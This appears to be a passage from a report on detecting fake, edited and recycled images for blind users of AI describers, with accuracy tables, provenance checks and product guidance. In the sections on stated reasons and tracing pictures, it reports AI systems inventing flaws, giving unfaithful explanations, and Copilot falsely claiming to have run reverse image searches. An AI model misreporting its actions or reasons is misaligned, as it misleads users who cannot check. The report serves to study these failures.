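| AI-generated or edited images | 360 | 240 | 600 |
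| Genuine photographs | 10 | 628 | 638 |

Sensitivity is the share of fakes a test catches, here 360 out of 600, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine images it wrongly marks as fake, here 10 out of 638, or 1.6%. As with human viewers, both figures are needed to judge how well the test works.

When fakes are rare, even a low false positive rate can make a large share of warnings wrong. If a blind person looked at 1,000 pictures and 20 were fake, Gemini would, at the same rates, catch 12 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 15 genuine photographs, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

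### Tests on generated and circulating images

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* tested 19 models on 66 real portraits and 132 synthetic ones. *SSAFE* (2026) tested a specialised detector on recent phone and web photographs and on pictures from 28 generators. Yu and colleagues collected images that had circulated online, usually as evidence for a claim. Some are wholly generated scenes and others are edited photographs, and human reviewers checked the proof that AI was used in each one.

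| Images | Model | Fakes caught | Real photos wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic portraits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1% | 1.5% |
| Synthetic portraits | Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% |
| Synthetic portraits | Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% |
| GPT-Image-1 pictures | SSAFE (detector) | 94.2% | 1.7% |
| Circulating fakes | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| Circulating fakes | Kimi K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% |
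| Circulating fakes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.5% | 1.7% |
| Circulating fakes | FakeVLM (trained to spot fakes) | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| Circulating fakes | B-Free (detector) | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| Circulating fakes | PE-518 (detector) | 22.8% | 1.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly marked almost the same share of real photographs as fake in both tests, but it caught more than twice as large a share of the fake portraits as of the fake images in circulation. The portraits were clean files from two generators, and the model saw four labelled examples first. The results on circulating images are a much better guide to how well it would judge the picture in a post about a flooded hospital.

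One of them, similar to the flood picture, was presented as an aerial view of a Jamaican hospital after a hurricane, and 16 of the 24 models accepted it as real. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact had reported that the layout didn't match the actual hospital and that the picture had a SynthID watermark. A describer with access to Google's decoder could therefore have identified it as fake.

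General-purpose models did better in this test than the ten specialised detectors. On average, they caught 51.9% of the fakes and wrongly marked 5.6% of the real photographs as fake, compared with 27.6% and 11.6% for the detectors. Having information about the events probably helped. But some models may have been trained on these images or on articles debunking them, which would not help with a picture posted an hour ago.

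The portrait results also show that the choice of model could greatly change what a blind user hears. Claude Opus 4.8 called more than two thirds of the real portraits AI-generated, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick called nearly everything real. Over six runs, each with a different set of four labelled examples, the models changed their answers at least once for about a quarter of the portraits, although some of that was ordinary variation between runs.

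### Small edits

Older forgery detectors look for local traces of tampering, such as a seam around a pasted object or a patch compressed twice. Many AI editors now regenerate the whole image when a user asks for one change, which largely removes those traces.

In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 1,950 photographs and 1,950 edits that Google's Nano Banana made from short instructions, such as removing a sign. The last row shows the results for TruFor, an existing detector, after they trained it on other edits by the same tool.

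| Model | Edits caught | Real photos wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| SIDA-7B | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| TruFor | 14.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| TruFor, trained on Nano Banana edits | 93.8% | 3.6% |

The first three were close to guessing. The last row shows a large improvement, but TruFor had mostly learned to recognise that Nano Banana had processed the file, possibly from the SynthID watermark, though Nguyen and colleagues could not confirm this. They took Nano Banana's output and put the original pixels back where the edit had been, so that the picture no longer showed any change. They also pasted only the edited patch into the untouched photograph. TruFor detected the picture with no edit more easily than the one with the edit.

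Such a result, like a watermark, shows only that AI was involved, so a flag could mislead users if someone had only asked the tool to brighten a photo.

The vision-language models in that study were small, but larger ones also struggle with edits. Yu and colleagues found the original photographs for 20 edited images, and counted a model as correct on a pair only if it accepted the original and rejected the edit. Gemini 3.8 Flash got eight pairs right, Kimi K3 seven and GPT-5.6 Sol one. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront to show that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 models got that pair right.

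Version B of the flood picture, with water added to a real corridor, may be somewhat easier to spot as fake because the edit covers more of the image. Still, if a describer finds nothing suspicious, that gives the listener very little reason to rule out an edit.

### Generators that the detector has not seen

Detectors are often less accurate on fakes from tools that were not in their training data. One measure of accuracy, AUC, is the percentage chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen photograph, so guessing gives 50. After training on Nano Banana edits, TruFor and another detector, MVSS-Net, had AUCs of 94 and 100 on new edits from that tool. Their AUCs were 41 and 69 on edits made with a different tool, Qwen-Image-Edit, using the same photographs and instructions.

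The drop can be just as large when the test images include both wholly generated scenes and edits. PE-518 averaged 95% accuracy on eight established tests, counting fakes and photographs equally, but 60.6% on Yu and colleagues' circulating images. A better threshold could not have fixed this, because the detector's AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, also fell from 98.6 to 56.6. In *REALIS* (2026), the average AUC across detectors fell less, from about 86 on the ordinary test images to about 75 on a separate set of images from other open and commercial generators.

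General-purpose models aren't trained to detect fakes from a fixed list of generators, but newer fakes can be harder for them to detect too. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested six of these models on AI-generated faces, and on average they detected only 50.4% of the faces made with Gemini 3.

### Compression, resizing and screenshots

Sharing a picture can damage the faint traces that a specialised detector needs. Yu and colleagues ran their ten detectors on the image collection from *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, which includes pictures that had passed through social platforms or been recaptured from a screen. B-Free caught 47.9% of the fakes there, compared with 94.2% in a collection of clean generator output. PE-518's rate fell less, from 99.7% to 82.3%. The collections contain different images, so sharing probably explains only part of the fall.

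Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of compression alone on one small vision-language model. Resaving an edited image as a JPEG reversed 16.7% of the verdicts they checked.

Shrinking an image can also make detection less accurate. Yu and colleagues trained two versions of the same detector, one for images 336 pixels wide and one for 518. The larger version caught slightly more fakes and wrongly marked only 1.7% of real photographs as fake, compared with 8.6% for the smaller version. An app with a built-in detector should therefore run it on the best available copy, before shrinking the picture for the describer.

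Vision-language models catch more fakes in screenshots than in the pictures alone. Yu and colleagues tested models on 126 fakes, both as people had found them, often inside a post, and cropped to the picture. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 61.9% of the uncropped images but only 34.1% of the cropped ones. The drop was largest when cropping removed both a sign of AI, such as a visible watermark, and text about what the picture supposedly showed. When cropping removed neither, the general-purpose models did about as well as before. Specialised detectors, however, caught five percentage points more fakes on average after cropping.

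A blind person who wants to know whether a post's picture is fake should therefore share a screenshot of the whole post with a describer. If the app also has a specialised detector, it could crop the screenshot to the picture before running the detector.

### Whether the stated reasons can be trusted

Vision-language models usually give a reason for their verdict, such as an odd-looking hand. A sighted person can check the hand, but a blind user has to take the reason on trust, even though the flaw may not exist or may not have affected the verdict.

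Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a model's verdict depends on the regions it cites as evidence. They trained a small model to point to the regions that looked edited, then covered one such region with software-generated filling and asked again whether the image was edited. On edited images, the verdict changed 76.6% of the time, compared with 36.9% when they covered a random region of the same shape, so the cited region did affect the verdict. The result was similar for genuine photographs that the model had wrongly called edited, at 67.6% and 36.6%, even though the regions it cited there contained no edits.

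Having to give reasons also made this model much worse at detecting edits. When it wrote its reasons first, it caught 20.3% of the edits and wrongly marked 13.1% of the photographs as edited. A version that gave only a verdict and the suspicious regions caught 60.1% and wrongly marked 3.9%. Putting the verdict before the reasons, with some changes to the training, recovered most of the lost AUC.

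The portrait study collected 3,738 reasons for the verdicts of its 19 models. When the reason was that a face looked too smooth, the verdict was more likely than usual to be right if the portrait was synthetic, but accuracy was 77.6 percentage points lower than usual if the portrait was real. This reason mostly reflected which answer the model had chosen, although "AI" verdicts that mentioned smoothness were right somewhat more often than those that didn't. None of the reasons expressed uncertainty or relied on intuition, whereas 49.1% of the human participants said they had gone partly by feeling.

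A model's explanation can be long without being careful. *CDH-Bench* (2026) describes a model that was shown a picture of a person with six fingers on one hand. The question mentioned a possible sixth finger, and the model went over the wording repeatedly, but it kept asserting that both hands had five.

*Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) reports the best result for stated reasons, with errors in fewer than 5% of explanations for images. However, it counted an explanation as correct if at least one of its reasons was valid, and the most common fault was inventing flaws. That standard is too generous for blind users, who can't tell which reasons are valid.

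When a language model is added to explain a specialised detector's score, it may point to a visible flaw that sounds convincing, even though the detector relied on a pattern no one can see. *EviDet* (2026) warns that such explanations can be plausible but unfaithful to the evidence. A second model might catch some of the unfaithful explanations. *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)* (2026) trained a model to compare explanations, and it agreed with human raters on 98.9% of pairs.

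Until describers have such a check, their reasons for suspecting a fake are most useful when they name a specific part of the picture. A sighted friend can look at the nurse's left hand if the describer says it has six fingers, but wouldn't know where to look if told only that "the textures seem unnatural."

### Detecting a fake when asked only for a description

In all of these tests, researchers told the models to look for fakes, but blind people usually ask what is in the picture. No published study appears to have measured how often a model that can recognise a fake when asked will say that a picture is fake in an ordinary description.

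Related research suggests that a model can register a problem with an image without reporting it. *To See or To Please* (2026) tested nine vision-language models with questions about blank images. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal signals showed that every model had registered the missing picture. Yet the rate of made-up answers ranged from 1.1% to 99.4% across the models. A blank image is a much simpler problem than a convincing fake, and the researchers caution that the internal signal may not have influenced the answers at all.

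*How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) studied captions for images similar to edited photographs, in which software had filled in missing areas. The captioning models had no information about which areas were filled in, and mistakes in the filling led to wrong objects and details in the captions.

Researchers could measure the gap by giving the same models the same fakes twice, once with a request for a description and once with a question about authenticity. Without waiting for that study, developers could have a describer app send the model the authenticity question for every picture, without the user hearing it, and add a flag only when the answer is strong enough. The app's accuracy should then be closer to the figures above, so it would still miss some fakes and wrongly flag some real pictures.

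### Using detectors alongside provenance signals

The clearest evidence of improvement comes from the portrait study. In June 2026 the best of 14 models got 87.1% right, counting real and synthetic portraits equally, about level with people in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later GPT-5.6 Sol got 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties, and it averaged 92.1% over five more runs with different examples. Its average stated confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, whereas some of the June models were overconfident by more than 20 points.

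Better training data can also improve specialised detectors. When the SSAFE researchers trained a detector on one collection of 50,000 images, it caught every GPT-Image-1 picture but accepted only 29.7% of the real photographs as real. With 10,000 more carefully chosen images, it still caught 94.2% of those fakes and accepted 98.3% of the photographs.

In the Microsoft report on provenance signals, Young and colleagues argue that detectors should supplement signed records and watermarks. They see detectors mainly as a last resort when a picture has no provenance signal, and as the main defence against people who use open models that add no mark. They estimate that Microsoft's detectors might be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, but call this speculation. They expect lower accuracy when AI has filled in or extended part of an image.

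Their main worry is that better detectors will earn more trust, which will make the remaining mistakes, especially missed fakes, more harmful. A blind person who has heard a describer correctly flag dozens of synthetic images has good reason to believe the next unflagged picture. If that picture is the flood scene, made with a new generator, the detector's good record makes the person more likely to be fooled.

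An attacker can also submit a picture repeatedly to learn which small changes make a detector accept it as real. In Microsoft's experiments, such attacks succeeded 41% of the time against an unprotected detector and 2% of the time after the team trained it on the attackers' images.

To make these attacks harder, Young and colleagues recommend giving only trusted partners access to detectors, limiting how many pictures they can check and withholding the confidence scores. A describer's developer could become such a partner, but without the scores, the describer couldn't distinguish a near-certain fake from a borderline case, and blind users would hear the same warning for both.

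## Recognising a real photo presented as another event

A perfect detector would label version C of the flood picture "real", because a camera recorded that flood. Some detector tests likewise count miscaptioned photographs as real. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared AI-generated pictures with 10,866 genuine photographs that people had posted on X with misleading captions.

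An out-of-context image misleads because the picture is paired with a claim that doesn't match it. To detect the mismatch, a describer needs the claim itself. It then has to find an earlier appearance of the picture, establish its date and place, and compare them with the claim.

Checking whether a photo shows the event in its caption requires evidence about the photo itself. *SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of an aerial image of flooding in Mabi, Japan, from July 2018, with an invented caption that places it in "City A" in 2025. A record of where the image came from settles whether the caption is true, but a news report of a flood in City A doesn't, because it isn't about that image.

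### How common recycled pictures are

Recycled and miscaptioned pictures still appear to outnumber AI-generated ones. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), the newest count to include both, covers 3,876 claims that fact-checkers examined between January and May 2026. It lists 1,124 cases of old or out-of-context media and 744 AI-generated images and videos.

The gap depends on what counts as AI. Including face swaps, AI edits and fabricated screenshots raises the AI total to 1,229. The sample is also rough, because ImageWhisperer gathered it by searching for keywords such as "deepfake", favoured results in English and had a Gemini model sort the claims.

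Chrysidis and colleagues found a wider gap for still images. They analysed 66,135 notes that volunteers on X, rather than professional fact-checkers, had written about misleading images up to January 2026. Miscaptioned photographs accounted for 60.2%, edited images for 23.3% and AI-generated images for 16.3%. AI-generated images were becoming more common and were over-represented among the most popular posts.

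The share of fact-checked claims involving AI-generated media has grown quickly. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of fact-checks up to late 2023, found that AI-generated images were extremely rare before 2023. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) found AI-generated media in more than a quarter of fact-checked claims by the end of 2025.

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network that includes fact-checkers, reports lower figures. AI was involved in 16% of the 1,605 fact-checks in a count EDMO (2026) published in January, and in 15% of the 1,525 in its September report, *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026). Both totals include false claims with no picture, and the September report does not count out-of-context images separately.

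A describer that flagged every synthetic image and nothing else would therefore probably miss the most common kind of misleading picture.

### Why the picture alone is not enough

*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that receives a picture without a caption and searches the web to decide whether the scene is factual. The small model behind the agent gave a correct verdict with adequate evidence for 1.7% of pictures without the search tools and 42.9% with them. Further training raised this to 52.3%.

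The test included errors of date, place and event, but the definitions require the error to be visible in the picture or its presentation. Version C has no such error. It shows a real flood at a real hospital, so an agent of this kind could correctly answer that the scene is factual, and the blind user would still not know that the photo was presented as another event.

The describer therefore needs the post's claim as well as the picture, which is another reason to share a screenshot of the whole post.

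### Four ways to trace a picture

Reverse image search tools such as Google's image search and TinEye convert a picture's colours, shapes, textures and patterns into a digital fingerprint and look for matches in their databases, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article "Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos" (2025). For a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Google found news articles with exactly the same picture, and many of the articles credited the photographer.

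Reverse image search fails if the search engine has never indexed a copy, which is common with pictures people post themselves. Stills from videos are also difficult. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) reports that Google Lens, given 16 frames from each video, found the original video only 26% of the time. Repeated text searches found it up to 60% of the time.

**Searching from a description.** A chatbot may instead generate a description of the picture and search the web for that, as most of the seven chatbots in a 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center seemed to do. A short description loses most of the detail that distinguishes one photograph from another, whereas a fingerprint keeps much of it. One ChatGPT model mistook a kitchen in Morocco, damaged in the 2023 earthquake, for one in Kharkiv, Ukraine, damaged by shelling; the description "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen"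 would fit both.

A single misleading clue can also lead an AI model to the wrong location. Grok picked out the Spanish-looking number plates and buildings in the Valencia photograph, but it relied too heavily on someone's "Venice Beach" T-shirt and placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

A blind user may not be able to tell which kind of search a chatbot ran. CJR reports that Copilot falsely claimed to have used Google Lens and TinEye. Some newer models can run a real reverse image search, but developers of image describers should make sure that their app does so and links the user to the matching page.

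**Working out the place from visible clues.** Road signs, plants and building styles can show where someone took a photograph, even if no earlier copy is online. Bellingcat found that three ChatGPT models were better at this than Google Lens. In version C, a sign in the wrong language might show that the corridor is not in the named town. The date is usually harder to work out, so this method could easily miss an old photograph of the right hospital.

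Some systems look for an existing fact-check. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that compares the images on a web page with a database of known fakes and warns the user about any match. *Fact-Checking at Scale* (2025) describes a method that searches the web with both the picture and its caption, then checks whether any site has already labelled the pair as out of context.

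These lookups only work if someone has already checked the picture, which takes time. In Chrysidis and colleagues' data, half of the miscaptioned images on X went more than nine hours without a note. Volunteers agreed on a note for only 28.4% of the posts. However, unlike a newly generated fake, a recycled photograph may already have a fact-check from the last time someone misused it.

### From artificial pairs to real cases

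Much of the early research used artificial examples. COSMOS, released in 2021, contained about 200,000 images for studying mismatched captions, with some real cases in its test set. NewsCLIPpings, from the same year, contained almost a million pairs of photographs and captions. Each false pair combined a news photograph with a caption from another story, chosen to be similar enough to seem plausible.

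Systems that searched the web for evidence eventually scored above 90% on NewsCLIPpings. But simple programs could do as well by measuring how similar the picture, caption and search results were, without establishing what the picture showed.

Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych (2025), in *COVE*, designed a system that tries to work out a picture's true context before judging the caption:

1. It runs a reverse image search and collects the text that accompanies matching pictures.
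2. It uses Wikipedia to identify people, landmarks and other recognisable subjects.
3. It has a vision-language model describe the picture.
4. A language model uses all this evidence to answer seven questions, including who or what is in the picture, where it comes from and when someone took it.
5. If the date or place is missing, the system looks for clues in Wikipedia.
6. It compares the answers with the caption.

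COVE and earlier systems were tested on NewsCLIPpings and on 624 pictures from real fact-checks, mostly from East Africa and South Asia. Each fact-check picture had one true caption and one false one, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The last two columns cover only the fact-check pictures.

| System | Accuracy on artificial pairs | Accuracy on real cases | False captions caught | True captions wrongly rejected |
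|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITR | 93.5% | 52.6% | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| SNIFFER | 88.4% | 56.3% | 26.1% | 13.6% |
| COVE | 86.7% | 58.2% | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| COVE, given the true context | 95.1% | 95.9% | 92.1% | 0.3% |

All three systems did little better than guessing on real cases. COVE caught most of the false captions but also rejected two thirds of the true ones, so a describer that used it would wrongly flag most posts with true captions.

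The last row suggests that comparing a caption with the facts is much easier than finding the facts. It probably makes the comparison look easier than it is, because GPT-4 wrote the true captions from the same context that COVE received. The search results were also more limited than those a describer could use. For the real cases, the researchers used the titles of matching web pages but not their publication dates, which would expose version C.

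Systems from 2026 do better, although their tests differ. Ni's SAFE-MR scored 91.2% on NewsCLIPpings and 75.8% on VERITE, a set of 1,000 examples based on real fact-checks. Both figures are macro-F1 scores, which weight performance on true and false posts equally.

SAFE-MR can also decline to answer when its evidence is too weak. In a separate test, it answered 80% of the cases and got 8.5% of those wrong. The error rate was 13.8% when cases were skipped based only on the model's confidence in its verdict. A describer could likewise decline to answer and report that it couldn't trace a picture.

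General-purpose models also judge claims more accurately when they can search the web. Rothermel and colleagues tested them on claims from early 2026, too recent for the models to have learned the answers in training. Claude Opus 4.6 judged 62.2% of the claims correctly without web search and 89.6% with it. GPT-5.2 improved from 42.0% to 77.1%. The claims included text and video as well as pictures, so the results don't show how well the models recognise recycled photographs.

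A correct verdict is less useful to a blind person if the evidence for it is poor. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on real claims that counted a verdict as correct only if the evidence was good enough. The winner scored 0.5455 out of 1. The third-placed system, described in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), needed only one reverse image search per picture and one language model request per claim. A describer could probably do that much whenever a user asks about a post.

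### Tracing version C

Suppose a blind user shares a screenshot of the whole flood post. The describer reads the claim that the hospital in the named town flooded last night. It crops the screenshot to the picture, runs a reverse image search and finds a match in a 2019 news article about a hospital in another country.

The describer then has to check that the picture it found is the same photograph as the posted one. *RW-Post* (2026) includes a similar step, in which a model decides whether a retrieved picture is closely related to the posted one and looks for signs of tampering. Without this check, the describer might mistake a picture of another flooded corridor for the posted one and cast doubt on a genuine new photograph.

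If the pictures match, the date is enough to settle the question. A photograph that was online in 2019 cannot show last night's flood, even if the describer has misidentified the hospital. The user might hear:

> Brown water floods a hospital corridor and reaches the mattresses of two empty beds. The same photo appeared online in 2019, in a news report about a hospital in another country.

The describer should confirm the date if it can, because someone may have added the picture to an old web page later. An archived copy of the page or a second early match would help confirm it. If the search finds no earlier copy, the photograph may be new, or the search engine may have missed an older copy.

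People can also look for a photo's earliest appearance online themselves. TinEye can sort its matches by age, and Google's "About this image" feature has shown when Google first found a picture. Both rely on the date the search engine found a copy, so the photo itself may be older.

It is unclear how well these tools work with a screen reader. The dates and page titles are text, but sighted users confirm a match by looking at thumbnails, which a blind user would need a describer to compare. If the describer ran the search itself, the user would not need a separate website or a visual check.

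### Stating a date or giving a verdict

The describer could say "This photo appeared online in 2019" or "This photo is misleading." The listener can check the first statement by opening the article, and it remains true wherever the picture appears next. Tonglet and colleagues found that people could reuse information about a picture's context to check several captions.

The second is a judgement about one post. It can be wrong even when the search result is right, for example if the describer misses that the post is about the anniversary of the 2019 flood.

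Stating the photo's date also helps when the user shares only the picture. The describer can't access the post, but the user knows the post is about last night and can notice that the dates don't match.

Mentioning the date isn't entirely neutral, though. Grice's account of conversation suggests that listeners will assume the describer mentioned 2019 for a reason. They would be right to become suspicious of the flood post, but mentioning an old picture's date in an honest post may create needless doubt.

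### Old pictures in honest posts

Many old pictures are not misleading. A newspaper may illustrate an article on flood defences with an archive photograph labelled as such. A health website may use a stock photo of a stethoscope that appears on thousands of other pages. People make memes by putting new words on familiar pictures, and the joke often depends on recognising the original. A describer that announced when each of these pictures first appeared would waste the listener's time.

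Automated systems can mislabel illustrative pictures. Rothermel and colleagues think that when a picture is only loosely related to a claim, its context should be labelled "not enough information". Their labelling models sometimes based the label on the text rather than the picture's context, so a harmless illustration could get a negative label because the claim was false.

A reasonable default is for the describer to mention a picture's earlier appearance when the post presents the picture as evidence of a later event. The describer can leave out the history of a labelled archive photograph, a stock photo or a meme unless the user asks.

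The flood post is a hard case because it never explicitly says that the picture shows last night's flood. The person who posted it could claim that the old photo was only an illustration. But many readers would take the photo as evidence, and some might donate because of it. The describer can tell them that the photo was online in 2019 without deciding whether the person meant to deceive anyone.

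## What AI assistants in use say about fake and edited images

A describer could look for a watermark, search for an earlier copy of a picture or use its own model to check for anything that seems wrong. The makers of Be My AI and of the describers built into Android and Windows warn in their published guidance that a description may be inaccurate, but the guidance doesn't mention fake images. Google has added origin checks to Gemini and its search tools, and these checks run when the user asks about a picture. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether any of these products warns a blind user about a fake image without being asked.

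### What the makers tell users

Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026) warn that Be My AI can "hallucinate" and may give answers that "do not accurately describe real people, places, or facts". Users agree not to rely on it for prescription doses or food allergens, and the company recommends asking a person if they have any doubt about something important. The section on Be My AI does not mention pictures that are themselves false. Neither does the company's help page, *Be My AI*, although it explains how to share a picture from the phone's gallery and ask follow-up questions.

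TalkBack, the screen reader on Android phones, uses Gemini to describe images. The only warning about quality in Google's *Use image descriptions in TalkBack* is that "some results may be inaccurate". On Pixel 9 and later phones, TalkBack can automatically describe every image the user lands on in supported apps. Google later added a button for asking Gemini questions and a command that describes the whole screen, according to *What's new with TalkBack 16.0*. Describing the whole screen could help with the flood post, because the model would also get the claim beside the picture.

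Google's newest describer is Guided Vision, a mode in Gemini's voice assistant, Gemini Live. It describes what is in view of the phone's camera and tells the user how to move the phone for a better view. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, reports that Google launched it on 1 October after developing it with Aira and more than 1,000 of Aira's testers. According to Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026), Google lists five uses: reading fine print, finding objects, matching colours and patterns, exploring a room and talking in several languages. Most of these involve things in the user's surroundings, where fakery seldom matters, but people can also point the phone at a picture on a laptop.

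Microsoft has published more than the others about how it judges descriptions. Its Narrator screen reader can produce detailed image descriptions on some Windows computers. In *Frequently asked questions about rich image descriptions*, last updated in June 2025, Microsoft says it scored descriptions of photographs, charts, screenshots and app interfaces for accuracy, completeness, relevance and usefulness. Its sample description of seedlings in a plant nursery suggests that the rows "may symbolize growth", so descriptions can include speculation about meaning. Microsoft warns against using the feature for medical images or for images in legal and financial documents, but gives no advice about fake images.

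All of these warnings are about descriptions that don't match the picture, so following them would not expose the fake flood picture.

The table adds the main chatbots, which blind people also use as describers.

| Tool | Maker's guidance on fake images | Origin check in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Be My AI | No mention | None |
| TalkBack image descriptions | No mention | None |
| Guided Vision | Not among the listed uses | None |
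| Narrator | No mention | None |
| Gemini app | Offers to help identify AI images | Google's SynthID marks and Content Credentials, when the user asks |
| Google Lens, AI Mode and Circle to Search | Offer to identify AI images | Content Credentials, when the user asks |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI said in January 2026 that it cannot tell | On a separate OpenAI website |
| Claude | Anthropic says it cannot tell | None |

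The table leaves out Aira's AI, Envision, Seeing AI, VoiceOver, Meta's glasses, Meta's automatic alt text, and Picture Smart, the image describer built into JAWS.

A lack of guidance also doesn't prove that a tool never warns users. A model might mention a visible watermark, or describe a picture as looking computer-generated, without being told to by the app's developer. But users can't rely on a warning that the developer hasn't promised, or conclude anything from its absence.

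### Google's checks need a question

Google added a SynthID check to the Gemini app on 20 November 2025, as Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. In May 2026 it extended origin checks to Google Lens, AI Mode (the chatbot in Google Search) and Circle to Search. 9to5Google reported that people could run these checks "just by asking" whether AI had made a photo.

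A signed-in user can check a picture in Gemini by uploading one file and asking something like "Is this AI-generated?" Gemini allows about 10 image checks in any 24 hours, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. Someone using TalkBack to browse a busy feed could hear descriptions of more than 10 pictures in a few minutes.

Google recommends cropping screenshots tightly around the image, which is hard for blind users who can't see its edges. A describer app could do the cropping for them.

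On the same help page, Google wrongly writes that if Gemini finds no SynthID mark, "it means the image or video wasn't created or edited by Google AI". A describer should not repeat this mistake. Further down, Google acknowledges that heavy alteration can make a mark undetectable and that a very small edit may not leave one.

Gemini's web and Android apps can also read Content Credentials, and support in the iPhone app is planned. Gemini accepts only records in version 2.2 of the standard or later and does not fetch records stored separately from the file. If a picture's record had been stripped from the file, Gemini would therefore still have to rely on a readable watermark, even if a copy of the record existed online.

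It is unclear whether these checks work in Gemini Live. Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live* lists the services that Live can use, from Calendar to Spotify. The list does not include verification, but Google does not state that it is unavailable. If a blind person shares the screen with Live and asks whether the flood picture is real, they would need to know whether the answer came from a watermark check or only from the model's impression of the picture.

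Google makes the TalkBack screen reader, the model that describes images and the watermark decoder, so it could check for a watermark before TalkBack speaks more easily than any other company could. It might wait until a user asks because of the cost, or the risk of helping attackers study the decoder. Neither would prevent Google from checking pictures in the background and giving TalkBack only the result.

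### A check that Be My Eyes could add

Be My AI runs on OpenAI's models, and Be My Eyes sends users' photos to OpenAI for processing. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also let developers automatically check files for OpenAI's own provenance signals, according to an update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Be My Eyes could send each picture to both the model and the checking tool, then combine the results.

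OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, describes a service that reports separately on Content Credentials and SynthID and gives no overall verdict. If the service finds a valid signed record, it can return the issuer, the model and the time of generation. A describer could use this to say, for example, "A signed record shows that an OpenAI image tool processed this picture on 27 July 2026."

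The service detects only OpenAI's own signals, so it would miss a flood scene made with Google's generator. The checks are free, but OpenAI limits how many can be run and raises the limit mainly for public-interest work such as journalism, fact-checking and research. It excludes general business uses and does not list accessibility among its examples. An app with a million users would probably need an exception from OpenAI.

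Some describers are moving onto the phone itself. Envision (2026), which makes assistive apps for blind people, announced in April that it was working with Google and the chip designer Arm to run scene description on smartphones with Google's Gemma 4 model. An app like that could also read a signed record on the phone, but a SynthID check would need an internet connection unless Google let the app include a decoder.

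### The missing test of unasked warnings

Research on Be My AI has focused on how people use it. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), for example, drew on interviews with 14 visually impaired users and descriptions people had shared on social media. These sources can include an example of a describer warning about a fake, but they can't show how often this happens, because people choose which descriptions to share.

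A useful test would put known pictures through the real apps:

1. Researchers collect 100 synthetic images, 100 manipulated images with their originals, and 100 out-of-context images inside their posts. They add genuine photographs of similar subjects, used honestly.
2. They record which pictures have a visible watermark, a hidden one or a signed record, and they keep those signals intact in one set of copies.
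3. They share each picture the way a blind person would, for example from the phone's gallery or by moving TalkBack onto it in a feed.
4. They ask for an ordinary description and save everything the app speaks.
5. In a new session, so that the first answer can't influence the second, they ask whether the image is real.
6. Blind participants listen to the descriptions and report whether they heard a warning.

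The last step matters because a researcher might count "a highly polished, cinematic image" as a warning when a listener would take it as praise. The listener might also not recognize the name of an image generator read from a watermark, as happened with the robot picture in Das and colleagues' study.

A hundred pictures of each kind would be enough to identify a tool that almost never gives warnings. A describer that flagged 3% of synthetic images would have only about a 5% chance of flagging none in 100 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so researchers who found no flags could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 3%.

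Comparing the asked and unasked results would also suggest a fix. If an app identified 60% of the fakes when asked but mentioned only 5% in its descriptions, the developer could probably improve it by changing the hidden instruction. If it missed most fakes either way, it would need a better detector or access to provenance signals. Testing each fix on the genuine photographs would show how many of them it wrongly flagged.

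### Still images when people ask outright

Until someone runs that test, the nearest evidence comes from journalists and fact-checkers who asked chatbots direct questions. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about claims just before publishing its own articles on those claims. Reporters wrote a neutral question that an ordinary reader might ask and sent it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4.

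Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Its published list breaks down like this:

| Error | Still images | Videos | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fake called real | 11 | 7 | 0 | 18 |
| Genuine material linked to the wrong event, place or date | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Genuine footage called AI-generated | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A television drama called real footage | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
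| Errors about documents and written claims | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Fake images that the assistants called real were the largest group, though not a majority. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro called an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane real. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash also accepted a fake image of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real, and Grok did so again after Full Fact had published its article.

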